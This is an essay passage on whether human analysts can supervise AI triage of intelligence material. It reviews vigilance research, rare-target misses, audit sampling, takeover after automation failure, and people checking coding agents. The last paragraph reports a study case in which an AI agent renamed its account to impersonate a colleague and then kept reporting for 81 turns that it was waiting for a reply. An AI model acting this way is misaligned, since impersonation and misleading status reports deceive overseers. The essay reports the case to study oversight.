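People who hold the design view can blame the design after any failure. To make the view testable, they have to say in advance which jobs are well designed. If supervisors in those jobs then missed as many errors as supervisors in badly designed ones, and were as confused when they had to take over, the ironies would look much more like limits of human ability.

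### Could machines check the machines?

Some people would stop relying on human checkers altogether. They can accept almost everything Bainbridge wrote about supervisors and conclude that if a person cannot check a machine that does the job better, another machine should. On their view, the decline of human skill will matter less as the machines improve. The CIA's Michael Ellis and the NSA's Tim Kosiba do not argue this in public, since both have said that analysts will keep doing the thinking. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* comes closest to this argument. It proposes a framework in which AI agents split up a task and assign the parts to other agents or to people, with clear rules about authority and accountability. The stated reason is that existing delegation methods handle unexpected failures poorly. The framework keeps a role for people, so it supports machine checking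 without claiming that human skill will stop mattering.

There is evidence that adding a person does not always help. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* reports three experiments in which people and an AI system classified images, separately and together. The AI did better than the people. People improved when they could delegate images to it, but the combination still did not beat the AI alone. Every image in these experiments had a known answer, and nobody was trying to hide anything. The finding may well apply to counting vehicles, but it applies less clearly to deciding whether a report is relevant. The airline safety record that Strauch describes also favours the view that adding a person does not always help.

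How well machine checking works depends heavily on whether the machines make different mistakes. In the launcher example, there are 20 launcher images a day, or 7,300 a year, and a model that misses 10% of them misses 730. Suppose the service adds more models with the same miss rate and counts a launcher as missed only if every model misses it. The table compares independent errors with a case in which every model misses the same 5% of launchers, perhaps those under a certain kind of netting.

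| Number of models | Missed per year, independent errors | Missed per year, 5% fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 730 |
| 2 | 73 | 384 |
| 3 | 7 | 366 |

A third model nearly solves the problem if the models' errors are independent, but it barely helps if they share a blind spot. In that case, the total stays at 365 or more however many models the service adds. Each model also adds up to 100 more false alarms a day.

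Models trained on similar data are likely to share some blind spots. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn military commanders about "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models removes the diversity of thinking that lets people notice what those models miss. Adding a person can therefore help even if they make more mistakes than the software, provided they make different ones. In the last row of the table, an analyst who looked at 400 random unflagged images a day would see about 15 of the missed launchers in a year. Recognising one might be enough to alert the service to the netting. But an analyst who learned the job by confirming the models' labels may have the same blind spot.

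The second assumption is that the checkers can handle new situations. A service can measure a 10% miss rate only on launchers it knows about, and the rate for a new type could be far higher. This is less of a problem for today's general models than it was for narrow detectors, because general models can often describe an object they have no label for. Someone or something still has to recognize that the object matters, and that may require knowing about events since the models were trained.

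Deception is the hardest case. An adversary who discovers that a certain netting fools every model will put it on every launcher, and the 5% could then approach 100%. The models' past reliability would not predict their performance, because the adversary would have chosen the conditions in which they fail. Supporters can reply that adversaries fool people too, and that a service can retrain its models, though it can do so only after it discovers the trick.

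A service could test this by hiding launcher images in the daily stream, including new types of launcher and some that its own team had disguised. If the models missed the same images far more often than chance would predict, or if skilled analysts found launchers that every model had missed, the case for doing without human skill would fail. If analysts added nothing even on the disguised images, Bainbridge would still be right about how automation affects people, but that would hardly matter for this task.

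### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about what people can do, including whether analysts can keep watching for errors that almost never occur. Grunspan and colleagues need them to, since their plan relies on officers to verify the AI's output. On the design view, whether analysts can do this depends on the job. Supporters of machine checking can accept that people are hopeless at it, as long as the models do not miss the same errors.

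Analysts may also be unable to take over a problem that software has been following. A service might need them to do this after an adversary deceives its filter, when the service can no longer trust the filter's account of the past month. Supporters of delegation assume that analysts could catch up by reading, but this takes time and is possible only if the service kept the material the filter discarded.

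If delegating triage frees experienced analysts to concentrate on judgement, they may get better at weighing evidence but lose their skill at tasks the software now does, such as recognising a launcher. That would be a good exchange only if sound judgement does not depend on the skill they are losing.

The last question is whether junior analysts can become experts without doing the sorting themselves. If they cannot, delegation with human checking would work only until today's supervisors retire. After that, the service would have to rely on machines to check machines, whether or not their errors were independent.

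## Can people keep watching for rare errors?

Supervising analysts spend much of their day on items that turn out to need no correction. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, mostly in laboratories and sometimes in hospitals, but hardly ever in an intelligence service. Some of their findings apply to machine triage much better than others.

### Mackworth's clock

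During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched a screen for the blips of German submarines. Noyes, in a short history of the research, writes that the operators worked eight-hour shifts, and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed they were missing many targets after a fairly short time. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council with tank crews in mind, describes the operators as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still overlooked more blips the longer they watched, which allowed submarines to get past.

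The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate, and he built a test that was even more monotonous than watching a radar screen. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second. It occasionally skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while other accounts say 12 per half-hour, so between 0.7% and 1% of the movements were skips. The missile launchers in the earlier example were rarer, at 0.2% of the day's images.

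Mackworth found that people who watched for two hours missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. This decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch is called the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments found it too. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

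These figures show a smaller decline than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests, since Mackworth's volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the skips at the end of two hours. Missing the rest may be disastrous on a submarine patrol, but an analyst with the same detection rate might be quite useful as a second check on good software.

Mackworth also found that people recovered completely when they took a half-hour break after the first half-hour. Another group was waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply. A third group was warned to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, adds that feedback on performance could also reduce or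 remove the decline. Interrupting analysts in the middle of a shift would therefore probably help them more than a briefing at the start about how important the work is.

### What makes the decrement larger or smaller

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, to find out which tasks make people lose sensitivity. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the ordinary variation in scores. The average loss was 0.71, which is fairly large by the usual standards of psychology.

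See and colleagues sorted the tasks in three ways. The first was whether observers could see everything they needed for the decision at once, as when one disc in a row is larger than the others, or had to compare each item with a remembered standard. The second was whether the signal differed in appearance (a brighter flash) or in meaning (a particular digit). The third was whether the items came slowly or quickly. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the average loss for each combination, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets.

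| Task | Slow stream | Fast stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on view, judged by appearance | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Everything on view, judged by meaning | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Remembered standard, judged by appearance | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Remembered standard, judged by meaning | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The table shows a loss of sensitivity in nearly every kind of task, though some of the averages rest on very few conditions. Showing items faster clearly made the loss worse in two of the four kinds of task. These results don't support Raja Parasuraman's 1979 conclusion that people lost sensitivity only when items came quickly and had to be compared with a standard held in memory.

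An analyst's work differs from these experiments in two ways that ought to help. Parasuraman counted a stream as fast if items arrived every 2.5 seconds or less, and an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each picture works far more slowly than that. The picture also stays on the screen, while the signals in most experiments last a moment. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist who reviewed the evidence in 1971, concluded that detections do not decline when signals stay visible. If that is right, an analyst going through still images or written messages may be fairly safe from the vigilance decrement. The same does not apply to someone watching live video, where a man walking out of a back door is visible only briefly.

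More complicated work does not have a consistent effect. When people had to monitor three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. But in several experiments with between 6 and 36 sources of signals, performance fell little or not at all over several hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that people in those experiments still missed many signals, so steady performance can mean that they were mediocre throughout. Practice may explain these conflicting results. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised over several hundred trials, until they could recognise the target without effort, did not decline during the watch, whereas people who had to think about each item did. An image analyst who recognises a launcher at a glance might have the same protection, and would lose it if the skill faded.

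Watching is also hard work. Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that it is mentally demanding and stressful, disputing an older view that people lose focus because they are understimulated. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley later found support for the claim about mental effort in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. On average, people rated the mental effort of a 12-minute monitoring task at 80 out of 100. Managers would therefore be mistaken to put tired analysts on monitoring duty as a rest.

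### The dispute over the cause

Suppose an analyst catches nine launchers in ten at the start of a shift and seven in ten an hour later. The most popular explanation, resource depletion theory, is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental energy. A rival theory is that the analyst has as much energy as before, but more of it goes to other thoughts. The analyst may also see as well as ever but have learned that launchers are rare, and so want more evidence before reporting one. Or the analyst may stop taking in the screen for a few seconds at a time and perform normally in between.

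The share of launchers caught cannot separate these explanations, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. Most researchers have therefore looked at false alarms as well. They usually measure sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the observer reports, F is the share of harmless items the observer wrongly reports, and z turns a share into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. If H and F fall together, the observer may simply have become more cautious. If H falls and F stays put, sensitivity has dropped.

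But good observers raise hardly any false alarms, so F can hardly fall further. Suppose an analyst has a true d′ of 3.8 all day and checks 200 harmless images an hour along with some launchers. In the first hour the analyst catches 90% of the launchers and raises one false alarm, which gives a measured d′ of 3.9. The analyst is more cautious in the second hour, catching 70% and raising no false alarms. The formula does not work with zero false alarms, so researchers commonly substitute half a false alarm, which gives a measured d′ of 3.3. Sensitivity seems to have dropped by about a seventh, although only the analyst's caution has changed.

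David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the evidence for lost sensitivity was an illusion of this kind. They had people watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some named animals without four legs, which led to false alarms. When Thomson and colleagues analysed only the targets and these other animals, sensitivity did not fall over time, but people still grew more cautious.

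Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objected to the theory and the methods. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. They accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but don't think this justifies rejecting such losses in every kind of task. That seems fair, but the average of 0.71 from 1995 is probably too high, because it comes from studies open to the same problem.

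In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani got around the shortage of false alarms by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A more cautious observer needs a stronger signal, so the whole curve moves to the right. An observer who has lost sensitivity confuses weak and strong signals more, so the curve becomes less steep. An observer whose attention lapses sometimes misses even the most obvious signal, so the top of the curve drops below 100%. A lapse, unlike caution, would make an analyst miss a launcher parked in the open on a clear day.

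With 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. Later studies have found less support for a loss of sensitivity. An online repetition with 129 people, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for caution and only weak evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) registered their methods in advance and reached much the same result in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports changes in caution, lapses and guessing but none in sensitivity. McCarley or Yamani contributed to much of this research, so it is less independent than the number of papers suggests. But a separate group, Román-Caballero and colleagues, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different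 task, and *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* also attributes the decline to caution and lapses.

The experiment by Gyles and colleagues comes closest to a desk job. Volunteers imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, which averaged a little under 500 for normal network activity and a little over 500 for an attack, and they had to press a key if they suspected an attack. The estimated share of time they were not paying attention rose from 5% to 7% over 12 minutes. But they also became slightly better at judging the numbers, and the share of attacks they caught barely changed.

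One display in five was an attack, which limits how much this result can reassure analysts who read text and figures. Gyles and colleagues compare it with two earlier experiments that also used digits. When at most 10% of the items were signals, the detection rate fell by 10 percentage points or more in several versions of the task. When at most 2% were signals, it fell by about 35 points within 12 minutes. These experiments also differed in other ways, so rarity may not be the only reason. But the items that triage software wrongly discards are far rarer than 2%, and nobody seems to have run a vigilance experiment with signals nearly that rare.

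### Why the cause decides the remedy

If watching tires people, a service should shorten the watches and rotate the shifts. If analysts have become reluctant to report a launcher because they almost never see one, they will be just as reluctant after a break. The service would then have to change what they expect to see, for instance by planting test images among the real ones. It could also tell them that it would rather have fifty false alarms than one missed launcher, provided somebody has time to deal with the fifty.

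A second analyst helps with lapses in attention, because two analysts whose minds wander at different times will seldom miss the same launcher. But if both report a launcher only when they can see the launch tube, they will reject the same half-hidden launchers, much as two software models with a shared blind spot make the same errors.

If people truly lose sensitivity as they watch, that would be a reason to improve the display rather than the schedule. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which a stronger signal made detection better and steadier over time. It also describes one in which researchers turned up the volume halfway through a listening task, and people detected more for the rest of the session.

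Mackworth's results are inconclusive. Resource depletion theory predicts the complete recovery after a break, but it has more trouble explaining the recovery after a telephone message, because a message can't restore depleted resources. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "qualitative and vague" at best, and a vague theory can usually accommodate an awkward result. In the experiments that vary the strength of the signal, lapses and caution account for most of the decline in detection, so an intelligence service that relied on rest breaks alone would probably be disappointed.

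Feedback seems to help with more than one of these causes. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which some people regularly learned how well they were doing. Their sensitivity fell by 0.40 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.09 for people who got no feedback. They also became less cautious than the others did and kept up their rate of detections. A supervising analyst seldom gets such feedback, especially on items the software discarded.

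A service could instead monitor its analysts' alertness. Dstl has funded work by Joel Martin, a psychologist at the University of York, on how pupil size relates to performance in visual monitoring, with the aim of checking people's fitness for such duties in real time. This might detect a lapse in attention, but it would not detect an alert analyst who has concluded, after months without seeing a launcher, that there are none to find.

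### When the target is almost never there

That last problem has little to do with how long people have been watching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a bit like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who rarely found anything also gave up on each picture sooner.

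A hospital study suggests that experts doing real work have the same weakness. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, so that half had cancer, they missed 12%.

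Radiology is the most useful comparison for machine triage. Like image analysts, radiologists are trained, care about the result, and examine still images at their own pace. An analyst's task may be harder, because the radiologists were not guarding against an adversary and cancers look much the same from year to year. The figures also suggest a way to distinguish caution from incompetence, because the same radiologists could find most of the cancers when they expected to find them.

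It is rational to demand strong evidence for a rare event if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Laboratory observers appear to learn the base rate as they go and adjust how often they report a signal to match it. Klein and Feltmate mention an analysis of 30 studies that supports this account of the vigilance decrement, in which people respond too readily at first because they overestimate how many signals there will be. For an intelligence service, however, missing a launcher could do far more harm than spending ten minutes on a fuel truck.

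*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, whichever rate they then faced. Analysts who learned the job before the software arrived practised with more frequent signals than someone whose first task is to check what a good filter has thrown away.

### Hancock's objection

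In a 2013 paper, *In search of vigilance*, Peter Hancock called the decrement iatrogenic, a medical word for harm caused by treatment. He argued that people can watch something for hours when they choose to and care what happens next, but fail when someone else makes them watch something meaningless and forbids them to look away. On this view, the decline Mackworth found came from making people stare at a bad display, and the sensible response is to stop making such displays.

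The radar operators are an obvious difficulty for Hancock, since the submarines were real and the operators knew what they meant. He could reply that the operators had not designed their screens or their eight-hour shifts, and that a blip on its own has little meaning to the person watching it. Klein and Feltmate note that jumping spiders show a similar decline, and that caffeine reduces it. The spiders' decline presumably doesn't depend on finding the task meaningless, although a researcher had imposed the task on them too. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, take the opposite position to Hancock's and argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. They may be right, but a service can't tell from this how far its analysts fall short of perfect vigilance.

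Evidence from real work is better suited to deciding this, and the largest body of it favours Hancock more than one might expect. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a trial with about 1.2 million women in the English screening service. Two people read every mammogram. They read some batches in the same order, and for others the second reader reversed the order. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, they should find more cancers when the order is reversed, because the two readers will be tired when reading different women's mammograms. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women with the order reversed and in 0.87% with it unchanged, which is almost the same proportion.

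Taken with the study by Evans and colleagues, this suggests that skilled people who set their own pace can keep checking for a long time but miss more when the target is rare. For analysts who check still images or messages, rarity is probably a bigger problem than the length of the shift. Hancock's remedy, a better-designed and more meaningful job, would help less with rarity, because an analyst can find the work absorbing and still come to expect nothing in the next image.

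### Drone video

Watching drone video is the intelligence work that most resembles Mackworth's clock. An analyst may watch one house for a whole shift, and the person of interest may appear for ten seconds. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then the second most senior officer in the US military, complained that having analysts stare at "Death TV" for hours, hoping to see something move, was a waste of manpower.

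The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 partly for this reason. In his memo, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, made its first task finding software to help analyse drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. He listed a lighter "human factors burden" on analysts among the benefits. The project was also meant to deal with the volume of video, much of which no one was available to watch.

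People were already missing things before software screened the video for them, so a fair test of triage has to compare it with those people rather than with an ideal observer. It is hard to say how much they missed, because the US services don't appear to have published hourly detection rates for their video analysts, or a comparison of the same analysts with and without Maven. Laboratory results, which are a rough guide at best, suggest that detections would fall early in a shift, because the signals are brief and the observer cannot set the pace. However, video analysts often work in teams and talk to aircrews, and these interruptions may restore their detection rate, as the telephone message did for Mackworth's volunteers. Analysts can also replay a recording if they know there is something to look for.

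Software that catches most of the movement in a video removes the dullest part of this work and probably finds people a tired analyst would have missed. It also worsens the original problem of staying attentive, because an analyst watching raw video has something to report every so often, but one checking good software seldom finds anything it missed.

### Auditing the discarded items

The same difficulty is easier to quantify for still images or messages. In an example with invented figures, a service receives 10,000 items a day, of which 20 are relevant. Its software flags items more readily than the launcher detector described earlier, and picks out 500, including 19 of the 20 relevant ones. One of the 9,500 discarded items is relevant.

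Analysts read everything in the flagged pile, where about one item in 26, or 4%, is relevant. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of the tools when tools were present 1% of the time, and 16% when they were present 10% of the time. At similar rates, analysts would wrongly dismiss perhaps three to five of the 19 relevant items the software flags each day. The software's label might make them readier to judge an item relevant, so the true number could be lower, but it could still easily exceed the one relevant item the software misses.

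To find out what the software is missing, the service has an analyst audit a random 5% of the discarded items, or 475 a day. On any given day there is a 5% chance that the sample includes the missed item, so the auditor comes across one on average every 20 days. If the auditor notices only 70% of such items, the daily chance of a find is

0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.035, or about 29 days. The average hides some long gaps. The chance of going 30 days without a find is 0.965 to the power of 30, which is 34%, and it takes 65 days to reach a 90% chance of at least one.

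By then the auditor will have looked at nearly 31,000 items. At 30 seconds each, the daily sample takes about four hours, which is half of one person's working day for more than two months. The 70% detection rate is also generous, because Wolfe's volunteers achieved it when one picture in a hundred contained a tool, and the rate here is one in 9,500. If the auditor also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless items, colleagues will receive about 136 false reports for every real one, and they may well stop reading them.

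The audit would also be slow to detect a change. Suppose an adversary finds a way to hide from the software, which then misses three relevant items a day instead of one. The average wait between finds drops from 29 days to just under ten. An auditor who finds a missed item ten days after the last one cannot tell whether the software has got worse or the timing was luck, and could need a month or more to be reasonably sure.

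Better attention would not change these figures much. An auditor who noticed every relevant item would shorten the average wait from 29 days to 20, but would still leave 95% of the discarded items unopened. Doubling the sample to 950 items a day would help more, cutting the wait to about 14 days even if the auditor noticed only 70% of relevant items, but it would take up a full eight-hour day. A random audit therefore cannot be relied on to catch individual items, however alert the auditor is. It can give a rough estimate of how much the software misses over several months, which is useful if the service does not mistake it for a daily check.

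## Can a supervisor take over a problem they have not been following?

A supervising analyst may suddenly have to explain a situation that software has been following for them. This can happen when an intelligence service discovers that its filter has been discarding the wrong reports for months, or when an adversary does something new while the filter works as well as before. Most research on whether people can take over like this comes from laboratories and simulators, where they have seconds or minutes rather than days.

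### Knowing the facts without understanding them

Situation awareness has three levels. Suppose an analyst tracks one missile brigade. At the first level, perception, the analyst knows that the launchers left their base on Tuesday and that fuel trucks went with them. At the second, comprehension, the analyst concludes that this is not an exercise, because the brigade leaves its fuel trucks behind when it exercises. At the third, projection, the analyst expects the launchers to hide in a particular forest by the weekend and asks for images of it.

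Software can provide the first level in a two-line summary. It can also add a sentence about what the movement means, but an analyst who has read only that sentence may not know what evidence would overturn it.

People can see the right figures and still badly misunderstand them. In slides on aviation, Endsley cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two settings had much the same digits, and only the autopilot's mode determined which one it flew.

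Endsley and Esin Kiris gave several reasons why people who supervise automation lose awareness. One is fading attention, and another is that automation changes the feedback people get. An analyst who sorts messages by hand may notice that a talkative source has gone quiet, whereas a summary lists only the messages that arrived. People also take in information more passively when they aren't using it to make decisions. Similarly, psychologists have found in memory experiments that people remember words they had to produce better than words they only read.

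### When the expert system failed

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested this with a car navigation task, in which people made a series of decisions about a journey. An expert system, which is software that applies rules to reach a recommendation, gave them different amounts of help:

- none, so that the person decided alone;
- a recommendation, which the person could take or leave;
- a decision that needed the person's consent;
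- a decision that went ahead unless the person vetoed it;
- full automation, with the person only watching.

When the expert system failed, everyone had to make decisions without it. People who had been watching full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had been navigating by hand. The delay was smaller for people who had been using intermediate levels of automation.

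People who navigated with automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those who navigated by hand, but they had a poorer grasp of what the data meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the shift from active to passive processing. People with more automated help did not report less workload, which makes a lighter workload a less likely explanation.

A single laboratory session is too short for people to lose a skill, so the slow decisions point to unfamiliarity with a problem they had not been following rather than to skill decay. These two causes are very hard to separate in an analyst who has supervised software for years.

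The experiment used students rather than professionals, and the main effect was delay, which matters less for analysts because they usually have more time than pilots. The loss of comprehension is more worrying for intelligence work, because analysts who can recite every movement of a brigade will probably feel and sound as though they understand it.

### Does more automation make a takeover harder?

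Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much a machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains this with alarms. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals a problem, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results within each one and calculated the correlation between rank and degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means that scores rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that they fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

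| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to make routine work better and easier, but to make people worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

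The results behind these averages vary considerably. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. In one of those two, Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation also did practically no harm after a breakdown.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable once the machine makes the decision, perhaps because people keep the situation in mind when they choose the action themselves.

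This conclusion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. According to the figures for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, two co-authors of the meta-analysis, had worked on both. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, so the results may apply more to beginners than to people who know a system well.

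### The dispute over nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning gradually came to doubt that the effect would appear among professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they listed simulator studies of automation going back to 1997 and described their own path as a "road to disillusionment". In a reply to a critic, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect experiments on simple tasks to predict how people will perform in a power station.

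Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three degrees of help from software that guided them. During the scenario, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better by the researchers' measure. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

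Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues were unconvinced. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), they accepted that their own meta-analysis included too few professionals in realistic settings. But they pointed out that the valve had failed, not the software. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the help they have been relying on, and these crews never lost it.

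They also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, which an experienced operator might know without looking at the plant. A more common method is to pause a simulation and ask people about its current state. As Wickens and colleagues put it, knowing that a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open. Only eight crews worked in each order of conditions, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't be compared with performance during the fault.

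The remaining objection from Wickens and colleagues is weaker. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and they thought these ratings deserved more weight. But Endsley's later review found that people's ratings of their own awareness agree poorly with objective measures. The ratings are a reason to investigate further, but they are weak evidence that the crews were less able to cope.

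The study cannot show what happens when the automation fails. Finding out would take an experiment that measures experienced crews before and after they lose the software they depend on. Debate has since shifted to what counts as a failure, because automation in airline accidents has gone wrong in more complicated ways than simply stopping.

### Triage sorts information but does not choose actions

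An intelligence service could take some comfort from both sides. Machine triage gathers and analyses information, so it falls on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified. An analyst who reads a ranked list still has to decide what the reports mean together, which may keep the analyst aware of the situation much as choosing an action does for an operator.

The evidence is less reassuring if the software also drafts conclusions. Analysts rarely order anyone to do anything, so making a judgement is the closest they come to choosing an action. When the CIA's AI "coworkers" propose the key judgements of a report, the analyst moves from making judgements to approving them, as the drivers in the 1995 experiment did when the expert system needed only their consent. No experiment in the meta-analysis tested this kind of work, so we can only guess whether the boundary lies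 in the same place for analysts.

The nuclear study suggests that what has gone wrong matters. If an enemy brigade moves unexpectedly while the triage software is working properly, the analyst, much like the crews with the faulty valve, has a surprise to deal with and a reliable tool to help, and may do better than without it.

If the filter has been discarding the reports that mattered, the crews' performance is weak evidence of how the analyst will cope. The analyst may even be worse off than a laboratory operator whose decision aid breaks down, because the operator can usually still read the instruments, while the analyst may never see the discarded reports.

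### Checking the work of a coding agent

The newest evidence concerns AI agents that write software. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they noticed they had stopped paying attention only when something went wrong.

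The researchers then asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks and pass them before handing in each task, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch.

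Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They left the other 43 in the code they submitted, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. On average, they were almost as confident about code with an undetected defect as about code they had repaired.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the task required. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the balance was not zero. The table shows how far participants got.

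| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes. The largest drop-off was between participants who checked the work and those who tested the right thing. In 23 cases, people did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five, they had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant, much like the failure of comprehension that Endsley and Kiris found.

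Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds for intelligence work, a service should worry more about whether its supervisors understand the subject than about how practised they are with the software.

People who found a silent defect spent an average of nearly 11 minutes on the task, compared with just under six for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing, presumably reading or thinking, so a manager who judged supervisors by how much they clicked would reward those who missed the defect.

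A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the silent defects that immediately followed a task with failed checks, but only one of eleven when a task with correct code came in between. Those eleven cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Still, it would be unwise to assume that one visible mistake by a filter will keep analysts alert for months.

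After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants went from fixing 28% of silent defects to 51%. In the second round, they aimed their checks better and were better at recognising a defect when the evidence showed one, but they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed.

Analysts know their subject and care about the outcome, so they might do better than these volunteers, some of whom said they had made little effort because the tasks did not matter. The results also depended heavily on which defects the researchers had chosen, since people fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. But an analyst who suspects that a summary is wrong may have no way to correct it comparable to entering a refund.

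### Where the trouble started

A supervisor who notices that something is wrong still has to find out where it began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents built on language models. They had the AI model Claude read each record from beginning to end and look for the earliest error that led to the failure.

In a run of 100 steps, the typical error appeared at around step 18 and became visible about 67 steps later. In one case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who looked in near the end would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague who seemed not to be answering.

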